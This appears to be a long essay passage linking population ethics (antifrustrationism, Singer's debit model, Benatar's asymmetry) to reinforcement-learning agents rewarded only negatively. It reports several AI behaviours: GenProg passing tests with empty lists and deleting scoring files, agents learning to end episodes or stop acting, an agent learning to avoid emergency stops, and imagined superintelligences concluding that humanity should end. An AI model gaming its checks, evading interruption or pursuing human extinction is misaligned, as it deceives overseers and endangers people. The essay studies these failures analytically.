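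This answer works well for Kate and the friend, who both had wishes of their own beforehand. It is less convincing for someone who doesn't exist yet. She will acquire all her preferences, including any preference for enjoyment, after she comes into existence, so she has no earlier ones for them to serve. Fehige would say that satisfying them therefore adds nothing. But Kate's wish may seem pointless only because she already has a life in which it plays no part. If so, we can learn little from the example about creating a whole life.

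In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) identifies another gap in Singer's account, using Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. Conditional desires, usually including the desire for water, matter only if the person is going to stay alive. Categorical desires, which might include a wish to finish a book or raise a child, give her a reason to stay alive. McMahan thinks Singer's account fits conditional desires, but that acquiring and satisfying categorical ones makes a life better.

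The standard examples in this debate avoid categorical desires. Kate's wish about the tree would hardly give her a reason to go on living. Dietz also discusses Derek Parfit's example of a drug whose only effect is to make someone wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which she can have immediately. That desire would hardly give her a reason to go on living either. A fairer test would be a pill that gave Kate a lasting love of the cello, along with the time and talent to play it. Many people would call that a favour, even if she had never wanted to be musical. An antifrustrationist could say that the pill is valuable only because it brings enjoyment she already wanted, but I doubt that everyone who values such a life is thinking only of that enjoyment.

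The pill example therefore shows that not every satisfied preference adds value. Fehige needs the much stronger claim that none does, and one example cannot establish that.

Someone who rejects the stronger claim might try to keep the verdict about Kate by leaving artificially caused desires out of the score. Dietz gives two objections. First, if a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, she still seems better off if she gets the book. Second, forming and satisfying more natural desires would still make a life better. This objection matters more here, because a person with 100 satisfied natural desires would score 100, and scores would no longer be capped at zero.

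Fehige also has to explain why creating frustrated preferences is different from creating satisfied ones. A pill that made Kate want a blue tree, when nobody was going to paint it, would plausibly harm her a little. Dietz points out that this gives some reason to count the creation of satisfied desires as a benefit. He thinks the pill example appeals to people because they believe that helping someone means giving her what she already wants, which is not a pessimistic belief. He looks for a theory that would capture this belief without a ceiling at zero, but finds serious problems with each version. A theory that ignored future desires, for instance, would imply that saving money you will want later does you no good if you don't care about it now.

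### Singer's ledger

Singer adopted a similar view to answer an objection from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Preference utilitarians judge actions by the preferences they satisfy and frustrate, so they allow other people's preferences to outweigh one person's desire to live. Hart asked why newly created preferences could not outweigh it too. If they could, it might be right to kill people and replace them, as in Knutsson's cases.

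Singer replied that creating a preference is like entering a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. On this view, even fully satisfied replacements add no more than zero, so they cannot make up for the frustrated desire of the person who was killed.

The debit model also explains the procreation asymmetry. A child who will be miserable for a year or two and then die leaves a debit that nobody can cancel, while a child whose preferences are all satisfied leaves none. But Singer saw that the model also counts against happy lives. Even the happiest people have some unsatisfied desires, so every realistic life leaves a small debit, and it follows that "it would have been better if none of us had been born".

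The same problem affects one of the model's successes. In an example that Singer takes from Parfit, a woman can conceive now and have a child with a significant disability, or wait three months and have a different child without it. If the first child would leave a debit of 30 and the second a debit of 10, the model gives the plausible answer that she should wait. But having neither child would leave no debit, so the model ranks that option higher still.

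Singer then compares a Nonsentient Universe, which never contains any sentient life, with a Peopled Universe of several billion self-aware beings. These beings lead rich and full lives, enjoying love, friendship, meaningful work and bringing up children. On the debit model alone, the Nonsentient Universe is better if anyone in the Peopled Universe has even one unsatisfied desire.

Kazez (2011) discusses this comparison in *Empty Universe*, along with a third universe of happy sheep. If every satisfied preference counts as a positive good, the Peopled Universe ranks first, because people can have more preferences than sheep. Under the debit model, a greater capacity for preferences brings no advantage and creates more opportunities for frustration.

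Singer avoids the conclusion by adding a second kind of value. As McMahan explains, Singer holds that pleasure and happiness, and perhaps love, friendship and knowledge, have value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. This value can make it permissible to create people despite their unsatisfied desires. Singer admits that he has to explain how to weigh the two kinds of value against each other.

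McMahan argues that no trade-off between preferences and other kinds of value lets Singer approve of creating people with good lives without also approving of killing people to replace them. Suppose a new person's life would contain 100 units of preference-independent value and 30 units of frustration. If the two trade one for one, her life has a surplus of 70, and creating her is an improvement. Now suppose that killing an existing person would lose a future surplus of 70 and frustrate a desire to live worth 50, a total loss of 120. Two replacements would add 140, so killing one person to create two would also be an improvement. Singer could prevent this by giving preferences absolute priority, but then no amount of other value could outweigh the new person's 30 units of frustration, and it would be wrong to create her.

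McMahan also objects that if satisfying a desire only ends a privation, no life could be worth living on a preference-based view. This is a serious problem for Singer, who wants to say that people's lives are good, but less so for Fehige, who already accepts nearly the same conclusion. McMahan adds, following Bertrand Russell, that being without some of the things we want is part of happiness. An antifrustrationist could accommodate much of this by penalising only desires that are never satisfied, although a lifelong struggle for something out of reach would still count against a life.

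### Killing people and removing their wishes

A view that gives no value to new preferences can still object to killing. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that thwarting existing preferences can make the world worse even if creating and satisfying new ones would not make it better. So if death frustrates the wishes of the person who dies, killing her incurs a penalty that never creating her would not.

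How much this protects a person depends on what would happen if they lived. Suppose a woman has 20 equally strong wishes about her future, and killing her would frustrate all of them. If she lives, 2 of those wishes will be frustrated, along with 10 of the new wishes she forms. That makes 12 frustrated wishes if she lives and 20 if she is killed, so she should live. If 25 of her new wishes would be frustrated, the total if she lives rises to 27, and killing her ranks higher. The new wishes that come true make no difference in either case.

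The protection also doesn't cover everyone. Singer thinks that newborn infants and some animals are conscious but have no preferences about the future, so killing them instantly and painlessly frustrates none of their preferences.

A third way to reach zero is to remove the wishes and leave the people alive. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her most important desires and attachments, including her career and loved ones, but increase her lifetime well-being. The essay argues that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would rather honour the attachments she has. A score based on frustration can count the pill as worse only if it still includes wishes she no longer has. Otherwise, a pill that removed all of Kate's wishes would guarantee her a perfect score.

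### Benatar's four-part comparison

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar compares a world in which a person exists with one in which she never does.

| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys that good |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it |

He reads the table one row at a time. In the first row, never existing is better. In the second, he argues, existing is no better than never existing, because the missing pleasure is not a loss to anyone. Existence therefore has a disadvantage and no advantage to offset it. A life with 100 units of pleasure and a single pinprick would be worse than no life at all, and a life with the same pleasure and no pain would only equal it, so the value of starting a life could never be more than zero.

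Benatar supports the four judgements by arguing that they would explain the procreation asymmetry. They would also explain why we feel sad about people suffering in a distant country but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Draper, in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts the asymmetry but denies that it is better never to have been. Suppose a life contains 100 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, so existing has a value of 99. If the absence of that pain is worth 1 and the absence of the pleasure is worth 0, never existing has a value of 1. Existing is then far better, even though all four of Benatar's judgements still hold. To reach his conclusion, Benatar also needs the claim that a pleasure is no better than its absence when nobody is deprived.

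Benatar defends that claim with an analogy. Sick often falls ill but always recovers quickly, while Healthy can't recover quickly but never falls ill. The capacity for quick recovery is good for Sick, but it doesn't make him better off than Healthy. But quick recovery is valuable only as a remedy for illness. The analogy works only if the whole value of pleasure lies in relieving some lack, and someone who thinks pleasure is good in itself has no reason to accept that.

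### Why Benatar treats ending a life differently

Benatar's limit of zero applies only to starting a life. Once someone exists, she has an interest in continuing to live, and death can deprive her of future pleasures. He therefore sets a much higher standard for judging a life not worth continuing than for judging it not worth starting. He compares a life that was not worth starting but is worth continuing to a film bad enough that you would have been better off staying at home, but not bad enough to leave before the end.

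Creating a child whose life would contain the 100 units of pleasure and the pinprick scores −1, but if a woman who is already alive has that same future ahead of her, dying would make her 99 units worse off. The best outcome on this reasoning is for existing people to live out any life worth continuing and for nobody to have children, and Benatar favours a gradual extinction of this kind. His argument doesn't support Smart's ruler in a world where people's futures are good, but it leads to the same empty world about a lifetime later.

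Some critics doubt that Benatar can keep the two questions apart. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue in *Better No Longer to Be* that his asymmetry, together with his bleak view of the quality of human life, commits him to pro-mortalism, the view that it is better to cease to exist. The asymmetry alone doesn't obviously imply pro-mortalism, because a dead person, unlike someone who never existed, was once alive and can have lost something. An Epicurean would reject that distinction, holding that death is not bad for the person who dies, but Benatar need not be an Epicurean.

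Benatar's view of the quality of life causes him more difficulty. Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, argues that the human predicament as he describes it is a fate worse than death. If so, the interest in continuing to live would have to outweigh a future that is bad on balance. It might, but the 99 units in the example above could no longer be counted alongside it.

A theory can also cap well-being at zero and still penalise death directly. Vinding's *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* describes views on which well-being consists in the absence of objective bads, such as ill health or a lack of autonomy, and premature death can be one of those bads. Death may count as a greater harm on such a view than on a theory that counts only lost pleasures. But if premature death counts against a life, so does the risk of it, and people who are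 never born don't face that risk.

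## Learning agents that receive only negative rewards

Smart, Fehige and Benatar argue about which outcomes are good and which actions are right. Similar arithmetic affects what programs do in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward. Designers often use negative rewards to discourage mistakes or wasted time. If every reward is negative, the agent can limit its losses by ending the task.

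### Rewards, discounting and the end of an episode

The total that the agent maximises is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor. Many tasks come in episodes, such as a single game or delivery, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way of fitting such tasks into the formula, which is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in an absorbing state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. Programmers often don't write this zero explicitly, because stopping the sum of rewards at the end of the episode has the same effect.

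An agent receives zero reward after an episode ends, and this default can determine what it learns even if nobody chose it deliberately. Suppose an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for every step. A goal is 20 steps away, a pit is 2 steps away, and reaching either one ends the episode. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns −20 and walking into the pit returns −2, so the best policy is to walk into the pit. The designer could add a penalty for falling in, but it would have to exceed 18 to make the goal the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are about −18.2 and −2.0, and the extra penalty has to exceed about 16.4.

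The figure of 18 holds only for this layout. If the designer sets the penalty at 25, the undiscounted return from the pit is −27, and the pit becomes the best choice again once the goal is 28 steps away. The fixed penalty for an empty world had the same weakness. Discounting limits the problem, because with a discount factor of 0.99 even walking forever gives a return of only −100. An extra penalty of 100 would then keep the agent out of the pit however far away the goal was, even if the agent could never reach it. A large enough reward for reaching the goal would also work, but then the rewards would no longer all be negative.

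Step penalties cause no such trouble when the agent can stop them only by completing the task. In MountainCar, a standard exercise, the agent has to drive a car out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) includes a version with a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal. There is no pit, so the quickest way to stop the penalties is to reach the goal. The penalty also gives the agent something to learn from at every step.

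### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove general results of this kind for idealised agents. They start from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer could carry out the calculations AIXI requires. Their simplest results are about a related agent, AIμ, which already knows the true probabilities of its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected return.

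The probabilities of everything an agent might observe next normally add up to 1, but in these models they can add up to less. Suppose that after some action the agent has a 0.6 chance of seeing a red light and a 0.3 chance of seeing a green one, and no other observation is possible. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

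Their Theorem 5 proves that this is equivalent to a more familiar way of modelling death, in which the missing 0.1 becomes a 0.1 chance of entering a death state that works like the absorbing state at the end of an episode. Every policy has the same value as before, because the death state only adds terms whose reward is zero to the sum that defines a policy's value. That sum includes every possible reward, multiplied by its probability and its discount.

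An action that leads to certain, immediate death therefore has a value of zero. No reward can come after it, so every term in the sum has a probability of zero. Two further theorems compare this value with the value of staying alive.

By Theorem 7, if rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ will not take an action that brings certain, immediate death. The proof assumes that at least one available action has a value other than zero. Since no reward is negative, that value must be positive, and so higher than the zero value of death.

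Theorem 8 covers rewards that are bounded and always negative. If some available action brings certain, immediate death, AIμ will take such an action. Any other action leaves some chance of receiving at least one more negative reward, so its value is below zero, which is the value of dying.

The proof of Theorem 8 requires every reward to be strictly below zero, although Martin and colleagues introduce the theorem as a result about rewards that are never positive and give a range from −1 to 0 as their example. If the agent could receive 0 at every step, staying alive would tie with dying, just as a world free of suffering ties with an empty one.

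Neither theorem covers actions that only risk killing the agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can take a safe action at each step for a reward of 1, or a dangerous one that has a one in two chance of killing it and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The first step has a weight of one half, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the safe policy is better. If we make both rewards negative, the values become −1 and −2/3, and the dangerous policy is better. Its penalty is twice as large at every step the agent survives, but the agent is likely to die sooner, which ends the penalties.

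### Why a shift in rewards matters when it stops at death

Adding the same number c to every reward doesn't change an agent's behaviour if every policy receives a reward at every step forever, just as adding a constant to the score of every world doesn't change their ranking. But when missing probability represents the chance that the agent dies, a policy receives the extra c only at the steps when the agent is still alive. The shift therefore favours longer survival if c is positive and earlier death if c is negative.

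Suppose one policy earns 0.4 at every step forever and another brings immediate death. If the discount weights add up to 1, the policies have values of 0.4 and 0. After we subtract 1 from every reward, the values are −0.6 and 0, so death ranks higher even though the environment hasn't changed. If the designer had included an explicit death state and lowered its reward by 1 as well, death would have a value of −1 and staying alive would still rank higher. The reversal happens because the shift leaves out the reward for being dead. Adding a constant for each person changes the ranking of populations for a similar reason.

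The pit example works the same way. If we add 2 to every reward, each step gives a reward of 1 instead of -1. The goal then returns 20 and the pit returns 2, but the agent does better by wandering forever without reaching either.

Martin and colleagues conclude that changing the range of rewards adjusts how strongly such an agent preserves itself. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They accept that a suicidal agent would be dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to self-destruct would be a significant design challenge. In the pit example, the agent takes the exit with the smallest penalty, so the designer would have to make sure that no harmful exit had a smaller penalty than the safe one.

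The theorems also assume that the agent knows which actions are fatal. AIXI has to learn this, and it can never learn from its own death. Suppose it gives equal credence to the hypotheses that an action kills it half the time and that the action is harmless. After it survives the action three times, it considers the harmless hypothesis eight times as likely as the other. Martin and colleagues prove that, if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of death on its actual course of action tends to zero. So after each failed attempt to die, an agent with negative rewards would presumably think the next attempt less likely to succeed.

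### Whether missing probability means death

Wyeth and Hutter question the interpretation behind these results, although Hutter was one of the three who proposed it. AIXI's predictions combine those of a vast number of programs, some of which eventually stop making predictions. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs in advance. The missing probability may therefore reflect a gap in the agent's model rather than a danger in its environment. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that the gap tends to match a real chance of death.

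One suggestion is to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent would consider every way of filling it in and judge each policy by the worst of them. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is a reward of zero forever. This has the same value as death, so the agent in Theorem 7 behaves as before.

With negative rewards, an action's value generally depends on whether a gap in the agent's predictions means death or ignorance. Suppose rewards can be −1 or 0, and the agent's model predicts nothing after a certain action. If the gap means death, the action has a value of 0, the best possible. If it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, the agent expects −1 at every future step, which gives the action the worst possible value. Under this second interpretation, the agent no longer has the reason to seek death described in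 Theorem 8. Adding a constant to every reward also no longer changes the agent's choices, because every future it considers goes on forever.

Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. The objection also applies only to agents that have missing probability in their models. In the pit example, the rewards actually stop when the episode ends, so the question of how to interpret missing probability doesn't arise.

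### Termination bias in imitation learning

The same zero has caused problems in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In a common version, a second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets more reward for moves with a higher D. Researchers have calculated this reward as either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. A move with D = 0.5 earns about 0.69 under the first formula and −0.69 under the second.

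Both formulas rank moves in the same order, but they can lead to different behaviour because the end of the episode earns zero under both. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that the positive formula encourages an agent to go round in circles collecting rewards instead of finishing its task. The negative formula fails in tasks where the agent is supposed to keep going, because the agent can stop the penalties by ending the episode.

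They tested the effect of the reward's sign alone in Hopper, a simulated robot that has to keep hopping without falling over. They fixed D at 0.5 for every move, so the agent received a constant positive reward and no information about the expert. It still reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, use the term "termination bias" for the tendency to end episodes early. They tested it in five small grid worlds. In the first two, an empty room and a room with a locked door, the episode ends only at the goal. In the other three, it can also end without success. In one, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In another, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door ends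 the episode whether or not the red one is open. The last has lava, which ends the episode on contact, like the pit.

The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Red then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and negative | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Negative, from the discriminator | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
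| Positive or negative, from the discriminator | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |

The constant penalty shows the bias most clearly. It carries no information about the task, but it still gets the agent out of the empty room every time because the goal is the only exit. In the room with the red and blue doors, the agent never succeeds with this penalty. In the room with four doors, Jena and colleagues report that the agent heads for the nearest one, which is red a quarter of the time.

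The evidence about the learned negative reward is weaker. Each percentage comes from 60 episodes, 20 for each of three training runs, so the gap between 93% and 97% is about two episodes. The differences in the last two rooms are larger, at about five and seven episodes, but they still come from only three training runs.

The last row tests a remedy from Kostrikov and colleagues, who let the discriminator assign a reward to the absorbing state as well. If the expert rarely ends an episode early, ending early should look unlike the expert's behaviour and earn a low reward. This can change the return a lot, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of −0.5 at every step after the end adds up to about −49.5. The remedy made a clear difference in their own robot tasks. Jena and colleagues argue that it works badly with several exits, because a single absorbing state cannot distinguish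 the right exit from the wrong ones. However, they tested their own modified version of the method, not the original.

Jena and colleagues instead recommend log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, and argue that it is unbiased. Kostrikov and colleagues had already argued that agents trained with this formula often learn to finish early, because the discriminator easily recognises an unskilled agent early in training and most of the rewards are therefore negative. The two claims are compatible, because the argument that the formula is unbiased assumes a perfect discriminator that rewards every expert move. The incentive to finish early depends on the sign of the rewards an agent actually receives, and an unskilled agent may not receive any positive ones even though the formula allows them.

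Designers still have to decide what reward an agent receives when an episode ends. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes three conventions for simulated robots. HalfCheetah receives −1 on its final step. Go1's reward never falls below zero at any step, so the robot can't avoid negative rewards by failing early. Ant receives its usual bonus for being healthy even on the step that ends the episode, minus that step's penalties.

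Another option is to end the episode without counting future rewards as zero. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can press an emergency stop. When the researchers treated a stop as a true ending, the agent learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. They had attached no penalty to being stopped, but a stop cut off the rewards the agent would otherwise have received. They solved this by treating the stop as an interruption, so that training still counted the estimated value of whatever would have come next. The same change would remove the agent's incentive to fall into the pit, because falling in would no longer let it escape future penalties.

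### Empty lists, silence and inaction

An agent can also avoid penalties by producing nothing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, includes a case involving GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by a process modelled on evolution. Versions of a program that pass more tests have more offspring. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

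GenProg's overall score was the number of tests passed, which is not a penalty. But each test had the same form as "all people are happy". A program passed if its output had no items in the wrong order, so an empty list passed. Also testing that every number in the input appears in the output would have ruled out the empty list.

The collection reports two related cases. In one, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In the other, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the contents of certain files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave every program a perfect score.

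Recent work with language models has produced closer parallels. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems, using software that checks each step of a proof. In one condition, the model received a penalty for each faulty step and no reward for completing a proof. Its success rate fell to roughly zero in all three training runs. The easiest way to avoid faulty steps is not to attempt a proof, an outcome Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

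When Li and Shi added a reward for progress, one run reached perfect success and the other two still collapsed. Every run succeeded with each of three kinds of reward that included no penalty. Li and Shi describe the exact figures as noisy, and each condition had only three runs, but the experiment directly tests training with penalties alone.

Their remedy is to keep a reward for finishing the task and penalise only specific bad actions. They tried this with a smaller model on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. So the model hadn't stopped acting, although it rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalties.

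In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse with rewards that were not all negative. Their language model received 1 for a correct answer, a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. If the penalty is 4, for example, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 80 percent. The best policy is therefore to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones.

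The researchers trained the model on a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. Even on 500 questions that it could answer well, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers made it answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control condition, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering.

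Che and colleagues explain that the losses on hard questions lowered the model's general tendency to answer, including on easy questions. Once answers became rare, the model had almost no rewards to learn from. A term in the training objective that should have pulled the model back towards its original behaviour faded at the same rate. A larger model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps, though the researchers ran this experiment just once.

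The model learned to stay silent even though silence scored well below the best policy, unlike in Theorem 8, where ending the episode is the best policy. A positive reward for success therefore removes the guarantee that doing nothing is best, but doesn't guarantee that training will find anything better. Che and colleagues avoided the collapse by requiring the model to answer every question and state its confidence. A separate rule then decided which answers to use.

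Designers can also penalise ways of doing nothing. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalises an agent that types commands for using commands that only exit or sleep, for using commands that print fixed text, and for taking no action in any step before the last. These rules are mainly meant to stop the agent from padding its work with extra steps, but they also penalise several of the ways of doing nothing described above. They cover only the kinds of inaction that their designers listed.

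### Ending one's own episode and removing other beings

All these systems ended their own episodes, stopped acting or produced empty output. Even the program that deleted files did nothing to any other being. The penalties didn't measure anyone's suffering, and a negative reward is a number used in training and need not involve anything like pain.

Another difference is that an agent's return includes only the rewards it receives. Suppose an agent's reward each year is minus the suffering of the four people in the first section. If the agent shuts down at once, its return is zero, although the four people go on suffering and their world still scores −160. So, by Theorem 8, if the agent can shut itself down immediately, it has a reason to do so but no reason to end the four people's lives.

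That changes if the agent has no easy way to shut itself down, or if its objective covers the whole world, including what happens after the agent is gone. Under a whole-world objective, shutting down does not improve the score by itself. The score improves only if there is less suffering in the world.

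## Two imagined AI systems that prefer a world without people

Philosophers have imagined AI systems that judge what happens to everybody, instead of maximising only their own reward. One gives weight only to suffering. Another also counts benefits, but gives harms much more weight. Both conclude that people should stop having children, and neither reaches this conclusion because of a programming error or malice.

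### Metzinger's minimiser of suffering

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Metzinger (2017) describes a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human beings in every field, including moral reasoning. It is benevolent and fully respects our interests and the values we gave it. The system arrives at anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence has negative value and that people should therefore not have children.

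1. One of our highest values is to maximise happiness in all sentient beings, and the system respects this value.
2. As a matter of fact, biological creatures almost never achieve a positive or even a neutral balance over their lives. Evolution has made them deceive themselves about this.
3. Suffering is not simply the reverse of happiness. It brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control, and many people already think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier.
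4. Minimising suffering is therefore an even higher value of ours, although we are not fully aware that we hold it.
5. In its present environment, the system should therefore minimise suffering and frustrated preferences instead of maximising happiness.
6. Nobody can suffer from their own non-existence.
7. Non-existence is therefore in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

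Step 6 is the condition that an empty world incurs no penalty. Metzinger adds that humans could not accept step 7 because of what he calls existence bias, our readiness to do almost anything to prolong our existence.

He presents all this as a thought experiment, without assigning it a probability or claiming that it will ever happen. He argues that we can describe, without contradiction, an AI system that becomes anti-natalist for purely ethical reasons. This system starts from our goals and works out what they imply, whereas the usual worry about advanced AI is that its goals might conflict with ours.

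### What the negative balance contributes

Most of the argument's persuasive force comes from step 2, but the conclusion no longer depends on that step once the system's only objective is to minimise suffering. The table shows how two systems score three possible futures for humanity. One subtracts suffering from happiness, and the other counts only suffering. Both give an empty world a score of zero.

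| Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering | Suffering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | −20 | −60 |
| 90 | 10 | 80 | −10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 | −1 |

The first system prefers the empty world only in the top row, so its preference depends heavily on whether most lives have a negative balance. The second prefers the empty world in every row, even if step 2 is wrong and nearly everyone is very happy.

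Step 5 allows another reading. The system becomes a minimiser "given its current environment", so it might go back to maximising happiness if lives improved enough. Step 2 would then matter throughout, because the balance of happiness and suffering in people's lives would decide which objective the system followed. Metzinger leaves the matter open, and asks whether the system would give avoiding suffering absolute or only relative priority.

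Step 3 supports only giving suffering more weight than happiness. Someone who would rather relieve a stranger's pain than make a contented person happier might count suffering twice or ten times as heavily as happiness. This view, weak negativism, still gives happiness some weight. The inference from "more urgent" to pure minimisation is therefore the weakest part of the argument, and everything after it depends on it.

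### A peaceful end to procreation

Metzinger writes that anti-natalists ask people to stop having children, so that humanity ends its own existence peacefully, and that they generally do not demand the killing of anyone who already exists. He imagines the AI system gently presenting its findings and trying to convince us.

A pure minimiser would have no reason to prefer this process. Suppose that humanity suffers 100 units a year, and that this falls steadily to zero over eighty years as the last generation ages and dies. The total is 4,000 units. If everyone died suddenly and painlessly, it would be zero. The system also minimises frustrated preferences, but only consciously experienced ones, and people who died without warning would never experience the frustration. Fehige's view gives more protection here, because it also counts frustration that nobody experiences. The system would therefore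 need some other reason to choose the peaceful route, such as a rule against killing, which its respect for our interests might supply.

Persuasion might not work either. Metzinger predicts that humanity would immediately declare war on such a system. A war would cause suffering, which a minimiser would have to count. The system would have no existence bias, so it would readily end itself if it had good reason to, but this would not reduce human suffering.

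Metzinger also writes that his empirical premise may be false, or that we might be able to make it false through meditation, new psychoactive substances or changes to the brain. The superintelligence might help us by redesigning our brains so that our lives had a positive balance, or by taking us beyond pleasure and pain altogether. He calls this alternative Scenario 2.

The two improvements in Scenario 2 would satisfy different objectives. Lives with more happiness than suffering would satisfy a system that subtracts suffering from happiness, but a system that only minimises suffering would still prefer an empty world, because those lives would contain some suffering. If people lost the capacity to suffer, the minimiser would rank their world equal to the empty one. Wild animals would go on suffering in either case, and Metzinger thinks that even a superintelligence probably could not free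 them. If the objective counts animals, neither change would bring total suffering to zero.

### Gloor's reply

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor sees many reasons why one might prioritise reducing suffering, and he finds substantial merit in the idea of existence bias. But his main objection is that the thought experiment leaves out the instructions that would determine its result. He strongly suspects that there is no uniquely correct way to teach an AI system ethics. Its makers would first have to decide what they meant by "ethics" or "altruism", and they might disagree.

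Letting the system learn our values from examples would not avoid these decisions. If it inferred values from what people actually choose, it would treat their wish to go on living as a value and could never classify it as a bias. It could instead work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent. But people's attitudes conflict, and there are many ways to resolve the conflicts. Depending on the method, the system might keep the wish to live and drop the belief that suffering matters most, or do the opposite.

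Metzinger's own view of ethics makes this objection harder to answer. He denies that there are objective moral facts, and describes the system as seeking the best way to make our intuitions consistent. If there are several ways to do this and no fact makes one of them correct, the system's superior intelligence is not enough to lead it to the anti-natalist one.

Gloor also thinks that a perspective limited to suffering and happiness misses people's life goals and the things that give their lives meaning. A woman might spend twenty years restoring a cathedral, be miserable for much of that time, and still not think her attachment to it was a mistake. A system that counted only experiences would count her misery but give no weight to the cathedral's importance to her.

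Gloor then asks what we should do if the system could not persuade us by argument alone. We could trust that we had set up its inquiry properly, or trust our own belief that the result was unacceptable. Ruling out the result in advance might preserve a moral blind spot, but if we ruled out nothing, the inquiry might end somewhere unconnected to anything we cared about. He doesn't claim that either choice is obviously right.

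Gloor proposes building AI that serves a compromise between people with different values. He thinks a good future should have the broadest possible support, contain comparatively little suffering, and include safeguards in case the plan fails. In his view, the need for broad support most probably rules out universal anti-natalism but allows Scenario 2. He also writes that it would be uncooperative to object to a utopia because its rock climbers sometimes feared falling. A pure minimiser would score that utopia below an empty world. Gloor is asking people who care most about suffering not to insist on an empty world, because others would have good reason to oppose them.

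### A system that counts benefits but counts harms more

The second system follows moral rules rather than minimising anything. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D’Alessandro (2024) asks whether an AI system with good moral principles would also be safe, meaning that it would not unduly harm or endanger people. He argues that some standard versions of deontology could make human extinction attractive to a capable system. Deontological theories hold that right and wrong depend on duties and prohibitions more than on how good the consequences are. They look like a promising source of rules for AI because they usually forbid harming people.

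Many deontologists today accept a harm-benefit asymmetry, a principle on which the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for giving a corresponding benefit, though not infinitely stronger. It is wrong to kill one person to save one other, but it may be acceptable to kill one to save a million. From this principle D’Alessandro derives an argument against having children:

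1. Procreation causes someone to exist who will experience both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pains, or helping to cause them, is a way of harming, and causing pleasures is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is impermissible unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of procreation to the person created are not dramatically greater than the expected harms.
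5. Procreation is therefore impermissible.

Suppose a child's life will contain 10 units of good and 4 of bad. On a simple count it scores 6, and most people would call it a good life. If harms count three times as much as benefits, it scores 10 − (3 × 4) = −2, while having no child scores zero. A million lives like this would score −2 million. Someone who accepts this argument can still agree that the child would be glad to be alive, unlike Benatar, who holds that most lives are very bad.

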